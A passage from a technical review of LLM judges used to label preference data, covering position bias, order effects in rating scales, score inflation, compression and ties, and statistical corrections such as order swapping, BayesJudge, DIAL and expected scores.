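- *Preference fairness* is how evenly its preferences fall between the two positions.

Some studies instead report a conflict rate, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines as the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two responses switch positions.

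Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same response both times on 70 pairs, whichever response comes first on 24, and whichever comes second on 6. Its position consistency is 70 per cent, and it leans towards the first position. Another judge might also be consistent on 70 pairs but split the other 30 evenly, 15 to each position. This second judge favours neither position, and its changed verdicts may just be guesses between equally good responses.

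High test-retest reliability doesn't imply position consistency, since a judge that always picks the first response is perfectly reliable in this sense. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges that combined high reliability with position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, 0.992, but also one of the highest position bias scores, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and 0.125 on the same measures. A developer who checks a judge only by running the same prompts twice would miss this bias.

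Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges on 22 tasks, with responses from about 40 models, and collected over 150,000 verdicts. They concluded that the position bias was not due to chance and that it varied significantly between judges and tasks. It depended strongly on the quality gap between the two responses and only weakly on the length of the material in the prompt. When one response is clearly better, a judge tends to choose it in either position, but when the two are close in quality, their order can change the verdict.

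Position bias should affect preference data more when the responses are several samples from one model than when they come from a varied pool, because samples from one model are often close in quality.

### Measurements from 2023

Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on pairs of answers that were deliberately hard to tell apart. GPT-3.5 answered each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, and the judges compared the two answers in both orders.

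| Judge | Consistent verdict | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude's preference for the first answer fell from 75.0 to 11.2 per cent, and its preference for the second rose from zero to 28.7 per cent. Much of its apparent position bias was a bias toward the name "Assistant A". Renaming had little effect on GPT-4's judgments.

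Adding three examples of good judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0 to 77.5 per cent, but the longer prompts cost four times as much. Zheng and colleagues also warn that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate, and that the examples might introduce new biases.

Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 models compare pairs of summaries in both orders and measured how often each model preferred the same position both times. The large model did so on 18 per cent of pairs, the small one on 21 per cent and the extra-small one on 56 per cent. In those cases, the large model chose the first summary 94 per cent of the time, while the small and extra-small models chose the second 91 and 99 per cent of the time, respectively. The test used pairs on which human annotators had a confident preference, so the bias could well be worse on closer pairs.

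The extra-small model was the judge in the same-size experiment. Its labels may have been useful there only because Lee and colleagues averaged its probabilities over both orders.

### More recent judges

Newer models still show position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and counted how often a model changed its verdict on which answer was better. The rate was 76.2 per cent for Llama 3 8B, 44.4 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and 25.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

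*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) ran a swap test on SummEval, a set of news articles summarised by 16 systems. Each judge saw two summaries of the same article and replied with a single letter for the first, the second or a tie. The researchers set the temperature to zero to limit random variation. The table shows the number of pairs on which each judge's verdict depended on the order.

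| Judge | Order-biased pairs | First both times | Second both times | Other inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Zhang and colleagues do not say how many pairs this test used. If it used 1,000, as their main experiments did, the order changed the verdict on about 14, 33 and 91 per cent of pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable verdict on fewer than one pair in ten. These models are inexpensive, which makes them attractive for labelling large datasets. The prompt gave them no room to reason, so they might do better with a different prompt.

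### Why the direction differs between studies

GPT-4o-mini favoured the second response in the SummEval test, but Yagubyan (2026) reports in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that it favours the first. That study had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. GPT-4o-mini chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 questions (72 per cent), which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance.

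This result may not reflect position at all. The paper describes A as the response shown first, but also as the response written by GPT-4o-mini, with B written by GPT-4o. Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge's preference for its own model family's writing could explain part of the 72 per cent. The paper also says that the order was random from trial to trial. If that is right and the letters recorded position, a judge that followed quality would have chosen A and B about equally often. But on half the questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in at least 96 per cent of trials. Either each letter always referred to the same response, or the order was mostly fixed.

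Even without this confusion, the two studies differ in ways that could reverse a bias. One used news summaries, a temperature of zero and a prompt that allowed only a letter. The other used general questions, a temperature of 1.0 and stronger responses. Labels and wording can also affect the result. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in which eight models chose "Response B" about 61 per cent of the time. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", or making minor wording changes, could move that figure by 5 to 10 points or more.

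Earlier studies disagree in the same way. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that ChatGPT prefers the second position, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, strongly preferred the first. The published direction of a judge's bias is therefore of little use to a developer with a different prompt and different responses, who has to swap the order of some of the actual pairs and count how often the judge picks each position.

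### What one fixed order does to a dataset

A simple model makes the effect of order easier to calculate. Let $q$ be how much better the first response is than the second, with a negative value if it is worse, and let $b$ be the judge's bias towards the first position. The log-odds of choosing the first response (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of choosing the second) are

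$$\log \frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = q + b.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with one extra term. Suppose one response is better by 0.4 and $b$ is 0.8.

- With the better response first, the log-odds are 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and it wins 77 per cent of the time.
- With the better response second, the log-odds for the worse one are −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4. The worse response wins 60 per cent of the time and the better one 40 per cent.
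- With no bias, the better response would win 60 per cent of the time in either position.

Suppose a developer compares responses from two equally good models, X and Y. Each model's response is better by 0.4 on half of the prompts, but the developer always puts X's response first. X wins 77 per cent of the comparisons in which its response is better and 60 per cent of those in which it is worse, or 68 per cent overall. If the developer had varied the order, X would have won half.

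The training pairs record that X's responses usually won but not which response came first, so a reward model trained on them learns to reward whatever sets X's writing apart, perhaps longer answers or more headings. Collecting more comparisons in the same order wouldn't help. A developer who compares a new version of a model with the old one, always in the same order, would see a similar false improvement or decline.

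Position bias favours one model when that model's responses tend to appear in the same position. If the developer shuffles the responses before judging, the bias becomes noise, even if the judge sees each pair in only one order. The noise still makes some individual labels wrong, but it doesn't favour either model.

### Four ways to correct the labels

The table applies the usual corrections to the same example, with a quality gap of 0.4 and a bias of 0.8.

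| Method | Judge calls per pair | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | The better response wins 58% of the time | More wrong labels than an unbiased judge would give |
| Average of both orders | 2 | A probability of 0.58 for the better response | Understates the preference |
| Disagreement counts as a tie | 2 | 31% correct, 14% wrong, 55% ties | Loses many pairs |
| Fitted bias | Usually 2 | A probability of 0.60 for the better response | Depends on the model of the bias |

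**Random order** takes the least compute. Zheng and colleagues call it the more aggressive approach and consider it effective at a large scale. The 58 per cent accuracy is the average of 77 and 40, and an unbiased judge would have reached 60, so this amount of bias lowers accuracy only slightly once the order is random.

**Averaging both orders** gives the same 58 per cent as a probability attached to every pair. The average always favours the response that the judge would prefer without its bias, but it understates the preference. A reward model trained on this soft label would learn a gap of 0.34 instead of 0.4. A strongly biased judge would weaken the preference much more. If $b$ were 4.7, the average would be 0.504, and the reward model would learn almost nothing from the pair. Averaging also requires access to the judge's probabilities.

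Zheng and colleagues **counted disagreement as a tie** in their own experiments. If the judge's two verdicts are independent, the better response wins both times in 0.77 × 0.40, or 31 per cent, of cases, and the worse one wins both times in 0.23 × 0.60, or 14 per cent. So 69 per cent of the verdicts that aren't ties are correct. In this model the bias changes how many pairs are counted as ties but not that 69 per cent, because it adds as much to a response's log-odds in one order as it subtracts in the other.

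At a temperature of zero, the judge always gives its more likely verdict. It then picks the same response in both orders only if the quality gap is larger than the bias, so the tie rule removes the close pairs. Based on the SummEval counts, the rule would discard around a third of GPT-4o-mini's comparisons and nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

With 1,000 calls, random order would label 1,000 pairs in the example, about 585 of them correctly. The tie rule would cover 500 pairs and leave about 154 correct labels and 69 wrong ones. The smaller set is more accurate, but it has far fewer prompts, and the Tülu 3 experiments suggest that new prompts are valuable.

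**Fitting the bias** means estimating $b$ and subtracting it. If the judge's probabilities are available, this takes no more calls than averaging. In the example, the log-odds in favour of the better response are 1.2 when it comes first and −0.4 when it comes second. The true gap is their average, 0.4, and the bias is half their difference, 0.8. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities recovers the unbiased 60 per cent exactly, provided that the bias adds a constant to the log-odds.

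Repeating the same prompt does not correct position bias. Yagubyan found that the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of 50 about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 86.6 per cent for a single verdict. But if all 11 calls present the responses in the same order, their majority reproduces the judge's bias more reliably.

### Estimating the bias: BayesJudge and DIAL

A judge that outputs only a letter provides no log-odds, so its bias has to be estimated from many pairs. BayesJudge estimates one bias value for each judge, and a preference and a tendency to tie for each pair. It updates these estimates as new verdicts arrive. It can also include human labels, with a separate record of each person's typical errors.

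Zhang and colleagues add the bias to the first response's score and subtract it from the second's, so $b$ is twice their value. On SummEval, $b$ is about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If two summaries were equally good, and ignoring ties, these judges would choose the first about 45, 24 and 1 per cent of the time, respectively. The DeepSeek estimate is also compatible with no bias.

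The method needs verdicts from both orders of presentation. If a judge sees every pair in only one order, a strong preference for a response and a strong bias towards its position lead to the same verdicts. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a single pair, and their simulations confirm it.

The estimates are less exact than the algebra suggests. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, BayesJudge returned 0.01 for a judge with no bias and 1.40 for a judge whose true bias, on the paper's scale, was 2.0. It identified the biased judge and the direction of the bias but underestimated its size by 30 per cent, perhaps partly because it starts by assuming that biases are probably small. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether the corrected verdicts make better training data.

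*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fits a similar bias for each judge, and collects over 410,000 judgements from 21 judges in both orders. It shows that the bias can be estimated even if every pair appears in only one order, as long as the pairs form a suitable loop. Suppose D is better than A by 0.4 and A is better than C by 0.6, so D is better than C by 1.0. If the bias towards the first answer is 0.8 and the better answer always comes first, the log-odds are 1.2 for D over A, 1.4 for A over C and 1.8 for D over C. Without bias, the first two would add up to the third, so the difference, 1.2 + 1.4 − 1.8 = 0.8, is the bias. This method needs no extra calls, but it fails if the judge's preferences don't fit a single score per response.

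Cai and colleagues also explain why they don't average the probabilities. Averaging shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, so the gaps no longer add up. With a bias of 0.8, two gaps of 1.0 each shrink to 0.87, for a sum of 1.74, while a single gap of 2.0 shrinks to 1.78. The mismatch is small here but grows with the bias, and in general no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the averaged data.

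#### Calibration on a few human comparisons

A judge with no position bias can still disagree with people, so DIAL next uses a small number of human comparisons to correct for this. It first looks for a ranking that the judges broadly share and, optionally, a few systematic patterns in how they differ. It then assumes that human preferences are a weighted combination of these and estimates the weights from the human comparisons.

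Far fewer human labels are needed if people share the judges' common ranking and differ only in how strongly they hold it, because there is then only one value to estimate. Ranking 17 models, the number in UltraFeedback's pool, from human comparisons alone means estimating 16 values, since only differences between scores count. Cai and colleagues prove that, with many human comparisons, the expected error is roughly proportional to the number of values estimated, so it would be about 16 times smaller with one value than with 16.

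If people care about something that none of the judges' rankings reflect, no weighting of the judges can represent their preferences. Collecting more human comparisons doesn't remove this error, and with enough of them, using the human data alone works better. DIAL therefore adjusts how much it relies on the judges. On three sets of human preferences, it produced rankings close to the human ones with few labels.

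DIAL requires several judges, a set of human comparisons and considerable statistical modeling. It also estimates a score for each item from its comparisons with other items. This works better for ranking models than for scoring freshly sampled responses, because each response appears in only a few comparisons.

### Does it help to tell the judge to ignore order?

Zheng and colleagues' prompt includes an instruction to ignore order, but GPT-4 still changed its verdict on 35 per cent of the similar pairs. They didn't test the prompt without this instruction, so it may have helped a little, but it clearly wasn't enough.

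Padolsey tested an instruction telling models to avoid position bias. With "(A)" and "(B)" as labels, it increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points. The effect varied with other labels, and in one set-up that had been more balanced, the models chose option A only 26.6 per cent of the time after the instruction. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" worked better, reducing the bias by 4 to 7 points, though a clear preference often remained. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the article gives combined figures with little detail on each model, but developers can't assume that the instruction is harmless.

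Removing the written reasoning may reduce position bias in some cases. Wang and colleagues compared judges' scores for pairs of responses shown in both orders. Without reasoning, the mean squared difference between the two orders was always smaller, even where the mean absolute difference was larger. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so the judges had fewer extreme reversals but sometimes more small ones. When judges ranked a whole list of responses, asking for the ranking directly produced the most position bias, and a method with an intermediate step produced the least.

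### Order effects in ratings

A judge that rates one response at a time can't favour it for coming first, but it often has to choose from a list of score descriptions in the prompt. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of that list affects the judge's choice. They had the judge rate each response ten times on a five-point scale, with the descriptions in a different order each time, so that every score appeared exactly twice in each place on the list. A judge unaffected by the order should choose each place about 20 per cent of the time.

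| Judge, rating summaries from SummEval | Chose the first description listed | Chose the last description listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

As with comparisons, the direction of the bias depends on the judge. Model size doesn't predict the bias either, since the larger GPT-OSS model was nearly unbiased while the larger Gemma model was the most biased. Gemma-3-27B's bias would push some ratings up to 5 when the descriptions are in the usual order from 1 to 5, and some down to 1 when the order is reversed.

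Position bias affects some responses more than others, so it can change their ranking. Xu and colleagues found that changing only the order changed which response was rated highest on 15 to 41 per cent of prompts. Developers often use the highest-rated response as the chosen response.

Xu and colleagues found that when a prompt asks for several scores, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Padolsey reports that the average clarity score was about 3.5 per cent lower when that criterion came last than when it came earlier. UltraFeedback avoids this problem by rating one aspect per prompt, although its judge still reads a list of score descriptions and four responses in some order.

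Averaging ratings over several orders helps most with the judges that have the most position bias. Xu and colleagues compared ten ratings in different orders with ten in the usual order, for six judges on two datasets with human ratings. Varying the order brought the ratings significantly closer to human ones in 8 of the 12 cases and never made them significantly worse. The largest gain was 0.083 in correlation, for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Where there was a benefit, three orders gave about two-thirds of it and five gave about 85 per cent, so a developer would need three to five ratings of each response, instead of one, to get most of the benefit.

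## Inflated scores, narrow ranges and ties on rating scales

Averaging over several orders of the score descriptions removes one source of error in ratings. A judge may still score every response too high (score inflation), use only a narrow part of the scale (score compression), or score the same response differently each time. These faults often occur together, but they affect preference data in different ways, and fixing one may not fix another.

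A simple model separates them. Let $q$ be the score that a careful person would give a response. Before rounding, the judge's rating is

$$r = a + cq + \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is a fixed offset, $c$ stretches or shrinks differences in quality, and $\varepsilon$ is a random error that changes from run to run. For two responses to the same prompt, the gap is

$$r_1 - r_2 = c(q_1 - q_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2).$$

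The offset no longer appears. If $c$ is less than 1, the gap shrinks, and rounding to whole numbers may then reduce it to zero. The random errors don't shrink with it, so they are more likely to put the two responses in the wrong order.

The next table applies this to four of the carpet answers, including E, which recommends scrubbing the wool with bleach. The compressed ratings use $a = 6.4$ and $c = 0.25$, and none of the columns includes random error.

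| Answer | Person's score | Two points too high | Four points too high, limit of 10 | Compressed and rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| A | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Training pairs | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

As in the earlier example, adding two points to every score leaves the training pairs unchanged. Adding four raises D and A to the top of the scale, where they tie. Compressing the scores into a narrow range does the most damage. The judge still rates the bleach answer below the other three, but its scores no longer distinguish those three from each other.

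Inflation also cancels out only if the same judge rates both responses. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges on essays from the ENEM, a Brazilian exam marked from 0 to 1,000, and found a 219-point gap between the most lenient and the most severe. The judges' correlations with the reference scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who looked only at correlations would have missed this gap. If one judge rated answer A and another rated D, the resulting preference might reflect which judge was stricter. Switching to a new version of a judge halfway through a dataset carries the same risk.

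### Twelve judges on the Tülu preference data

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, looked for these faults in the Tülu 3 preference data. They took 5,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and had 12 judges rate each response separately, with no reference answer. They used 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scales and collected ten ratings of each response at temperature 0.7. Three of the judges, two versions of Selene and one of Prometheus, were models fine-tuned for judging.

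On the ten-point scale, chosen responses often averaged above 8. Rejected responses scored only slightly lower, and Qwen2.5 70B and Selene gave them averages between 7 and 8.

Such scores leave little room to separate two responses. On the ten-point scale, Llama 70B scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one in 61.2 per cent of pairs, scored the two equally in 27.1 per cent, and scored the rejected response higher in 11.7 per cent. It was therefore right on 84 per cent of the pairs that it separated. On the five-point scale, 42.5 per cent of pairs were ties, and it was right on 87 per cent of the rest.

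The same arithmetic for some of the other judges gives the following figures.

| Judge | Ties, 1–5 | Correct when not tied, 1–5 | Ties, 1–10 | Correct when not tied, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 43.8% | 89% | 34.0% | 85% |
| Llama 70B | 42.5% | 87% | 27.1% | 84% |
| GLM4 32B | 51.5% | 82% | 43.6% | 79% |
| Phi-4 14B | 62.2% | 78% | 39.7% | 71% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.4% | 76% | 27.9% | 69% |
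| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 55% | 33.8% | 52% |
| Llama 8B | 42.8% | 57% | 22.9% | 55% |

All 12 judges had fewer ties on the longer scale, but they were also less accurate on the pairs they separated, because the extra pairs that a longer scale separates are the hard ones. For Llama 70B, the share of ties fell by 15.4 points, of which 11.1 went to correct verdicts and 4.3 to wrong ones. The longer scale was still worthwhile, since about 72 per cent of these added verdicts were correct.

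For the weakest judges, low accuracy was a bigger problem than ties. Llama 8B had the fewest ties of any judge on the ten-point scale, but when it picked a winner it was right only 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Breaking its ties would mostly add random labels.

The reference labels in this test came from GPT-4, not people, so the figures measure how well each judge reproduced another model's preferences. Some ties may also have been reasonable, since the Tülu pipeline could choose one response over another when its mean rating was only a quarter of a point higher, and a careful person might have rated the two equal.

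#### Different scores on different runs

The ten ratings a judge gave the same response often differed. Girrbach and colleagues found that a single rating matched the judge's most frequent rating of that response 70 to 80 per cent of the time for the most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, and 40 to 50 per cent of the time for Llama 8B and Prometheus.

If a developer samples one rating each for carpet answers A and B, using the judge's probabilities given earlier, B scores higher 42 per cent of the time, A scores higher 18 per cent of the time, and they tie 40 per cent of the time. If the judge always printed its most likely score, the two answers would tie every time. In this example, random sampling therefore breaks the tie 60 per cent of the time, but 30 per cent of those results wrongly favour A.

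This may explain why Llama 8B, one of the least stable judges, had so few ties. A low tie rate is a good sign only if the judge also gives the same verdicts when asked again.

Newer judges are not fully stable either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 judgements against written criteria and got the same verdict on 71 (87 per cent). Luna accepts only a temperature of 1.0, so developers can't reduce its randomness to make it more consistent.

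### Are the scores really too high?

An average of 8 out of 10 is inflated only if people would have given the same responses a lower score, and Girrbach and colleagues had no human ratings of the Tülu responses to compare with. Studies that do have human ratings differ on whether models rate too high or too low.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models rate how relevant passages were to search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. Depending on the model and which of two passage collections it rated, the models scored 45 to 67 per cent of passages above the human label (the *overrate ratio*) and only 5 to 12 per cent below it. On average, their scores were 0.46 to 0.90 points higher than the human ones (the *mean bias*), which is a lot on a scale with four steps.

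Most of these errors were mild. The models seldom gave an irrelevant passage a 3, but they often gave it a 1 or 2. This inflation narrows the gap between bad and good items, because it raises the ratings of only the bad ones. When Yu and colleagues shortened a passage without changing its meaning, its rating tended to fall, and when they expanded a passage with a low rating, the rating tended to rise. If judges treat answers to a prompt the same way, padding a weak answer would bring its rating closer to that of a good one.

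The judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study erred in the opposite direction. Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used graded scales to score seven sets of essays, dialogues and assistants' replies. On six of the seven, including the set of assistants' replies, all three models gave lower scores on average than the human raters. On essays by English learners, 36.3 per cent of the human labels were a 4 or 5, but no model gave those scores more than 4.2 per cent of the time. Almost half of the essay labels lay halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. The rounding exaggerates the gap but doesn't account for all of it. The researchers suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention, but they also list a tendency of the models to avoid top scores as a possible cause.

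The two studies differ in the age and size of their judges, the material and the instructions. Rating a search result for relevance also differs considerably from rating an answer for quality. A developer therefore can't assume that a new judge will be generous. Severe judges can also compress scores, as they did with the essays, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both extremes and clustered their scores near the middle.

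### How many scores a judge uses

Judges use little of a 0 to 100 scale. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 responses from UltraFeedback in five formats, including a simple yes or no, a 1 to 5 rating and a 0 to 100 score. They then calculated how many equally used levels would separate the responses as finely as each judge's actual scores did. The 0 to 100 scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 such levels, two to three times as many as the 1 to 5 scale, although it has twenty times as many numbers. The results depended much more on the format than on the judge.

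In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. Ties made up 67 per cent of pairs, compared with the roughly 5 per cent expected if it had spread its scores evenly and at random over those values. With four responses to a prompt, at least two tied for the highest score 99 per cent of the time, so a developer looking for the best response would nearly always have had to pick at random among the tied ones.

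Wang and colleagues found that a longer scale can even increase the number of ties. When they lengthened their scale from 1–9 to 1–99, the share of pairs that tied on the most likely score rose slightly for GPT-4o, to 20 per cent, but fell to 24 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

Some common measures of agreement hide the problem of ties. Kendall's tau-b corrects for ties, and by that measure Gondara and colleagues' yes-or-no judgements ranked best of the five formats. By tau-a, which does not correct for them, the same judgements ranked last. They also ranked last in how often the judge's top choice was right, because 77 to 78 per cent of prompts had more than one response with the top score.

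### Why ratings bunch together

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges rate generously because most responses look strong in isolation. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) partly tests this explanation. Its judges used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate answers whose correctness a benchmark had already established. They rated the answers both with and without the correct answer in the prompt.

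| | Average rating of correct answers | Average rating of incorrect answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
| With the correct answer | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 |

Without a reference answer, the judges scored incorrect answers 0.72 points higher and correct ones 0.99 points lower, so their ratings moved toward the middle of the scale rather than simply rising. This supports Girrbach and colleagues' explanation of compression better than their explanation of generosity. However, the questions each had one right answer, and a reference can't be as definitive for the tone of a letter or the plot of a story.

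#### Favoured numbers

Judges may also favour some numbers over others, regardless of what they stand for. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models rate the coherence of news summaries on a five-step scale, and changed only the numbers, from 0–4 to 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. Small Qwen 2.5 models favoured 2 both on the 0–4 scale, where it is the middle score, and on the 2–6 scale, where it is the worst. The models' assessment of the summaries can't explain this, because a 2 means something different on each scale. Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters mostly gave a 4 on the 2–6 scale.

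The choice of numbers also affected how closely the judges' ratings matched human ratings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.26 on the 2–6 scale and 0.43 on the 3–7 scale. For Qwen 2.5 14B, it was 0.47 on the usual 1–5 scale and 0.31 on the 2–6 scale.

Favoured numbers also explain why the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, mentioned earlier, changed so many of GPT-5-mini's ratings. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 78.9 per cent of 2,284 ratings on the 0–5 scale, but gave 7.0 in 58.5 per cent of them on the 6.2–7.2 scale. A 7.0 converts to 80 out of 100, so an answer with full marks on the first scale lost 20 points if the model gave it the round number 7.0 instead of 7.2 on the second. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 changed the ratings much less because its favoured score, 2.0, is near the top.

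The scale's endpoints mattered more than its width. Widening the scale from 0.74–1.48 to 0.74–15.74 reduced the share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points from 16.0 to 9.6 per cent. But on a scale of 3.7–4.7, which is also wider than 0.74–1.48, the share was 59.2 per cent.

Kim and colleagues tested 17 judges, but the published comparison covers only two scales, 0–5 and 0.74–1.48, on science and mathematics questions. The share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3 per cent for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 99.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger judges were generally steadier, though Qwen3 8B was steadier than the larger models in its family.

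The two explanations are compatible, since a judge that isn't sure how good a response is may fall back on a number it often writes. Neither accounts for all the bunching, however, because responses to one prompt may really be similar in quality. GPT-5-mini, for example, gave its many perfect scores to its own answers to problems it could often solve.

### When the edge of the scale looks like bias

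The limits of a rating scale can make a judge seem to favour one group of responses when it doesn't. Suppose a judge adds 1.5 points to everything, and a researcher compares its scores with human ones for two groups of responses. People gave the better group 9.5 on average and the weaker group 8. The judge's scores would be 11 and 9.5, but the scale stops at 10, so the judge gives 10 and 9.5. It appears to have raised the weaker group by 1.5 points and the better one by only 0.5, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that it favours the weaker group.

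Random errors can also make a judge seem to inflate its scores. Suppose a judge's errors push its score up by one point 20 per cent of the time and down by one point 20 per cent of the time. On a scale from 0 to 3, it can't go below 0, so it overrates 20 per cent of the passages that people labelled 0 (irrelevant) and underrates none. Its mean bias on them is +0.2 points, even though the underlying errors are equally likely in both directions. Search collections contain many irrelevant passages, so this effect may explain part of the overrating that Yu and colleagues measured. It can hardly explain all of it, because the models overrated around half of all passages.

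Auditors can test for a ceiling effect by checking whether the supposed bias is confined to scores near the edge of the scale. A response with an average of 4.9 out of 5 can fall a long way but can hardly rise, so any disturbance would lower its average. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies how prior scores affect a judge's rating, ran this check after finding that ratings tended to fall. The falls were somewhat larger near the top, but the ceiling alone didn't explain the result, because 50 of 60 changes further from the limit were also downward, and the average change across all 60 was a fall of 0.23 points.

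### Reading the probabilities instead of the number

The expected score, described earlier, is the most direct remedy for ties. Girrbach and colleagues tested it on ten sets of labelled pairs, with a scale from 1 to 10. They also tested the probability that the judge answered "yes" when asked whether a response was good. The table shows average accuracy. The researchers broke ties between whole-number ratings at random.

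| Judge | Whole-number rating | Expected score | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% |

Expected scores gained four to six points for three of the judges. Random tie-breaking inflates the accuracy of the whole-number ratings. A judge that ties on half of all pairs, gets 40 per cent right and gets 10 per cent wrong scores 65 per cent, because random tie-breaking gets about half the ties right. A developer who discards ties would keep only the half of the pairs that the judge did not tie.

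The correlation with reference ratings barely changed for these three judges. For Llama, for instance, it was 0.61 with whole numbers and 0.60 with expected scores. Expected scores therefore don't seem to improve the judge's general estimate of how good a response is, but they recover small differences that rounding had hidden. The benefit was larger when the task was to rank 22 models' responses to the same prompt. Llama's average rank correlation with a ranking by GPT-5-mini rose from 0.30 to 0.45.

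The method can fail badly. With Qwen3 14B, accuracy fell from 74 to 64 per cent, and the rankings of the 22 responses had a correlation of −0.15 with the reference, worse than random. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is the "10" problem described earlier, since Qwen models split numbers into single digits. Before relying on expected scores, a developer should compare them with printed ones on a few hundred labelled pairs.

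Expected scores also add little when the judge puts nearly all its probability on one number. The small models in Yu and colleagues' study did this even when they were wrong. Gemma's average confidence was 0.989 when it wrongly called a passage relevant and 0.987 when it was right. Wang and colleagues showed that probability also concentrates on one number after a judge writes out its reasoning.

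For judges whose probabilities are unreliable, Girrbach and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations just before it would write a score. The probe raised accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent for Prometheus, which had failed to follow the prompts for the other two methods, and from 74 to 78 per cent for Qwen3 14B. It needs its own training pairs, but these don't have to come from people. They can be made by assuming that a strong model's response is better than a weak model's. Training on these worked about as well on the labelled pairs, though less well for ranking the 22 responses.

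#### Other ways to summarise the probabilities

Wang and colleagues compared the expected score with several alternatives and found that ties explain most of the differences in accuracy. When a method that returns whole numbers didn't produce a tie, it was about as accurate as the expected score.

A developer who needs whole numbers can therefore use a long scale and round the expected score instead of taking the most likely number. On the scale from 1 to 99, this cut GPT-4o's ties from 20 per cent to 3 per cent and gave an accuracy of 86.5 per cent on RewardBench. The unrounded expected score on the scale from 1 to 9 was still 1.5 points more accurate.

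A cautious version of the expected score subtracts a penalty that grows with the probability of scores well below the average, so a response loses points if the judge rates it as probably excellent but possibly terrible. This raised accuracy by a further 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, though gains this small may not carry over to other data.

### Changing the prompt or the scale

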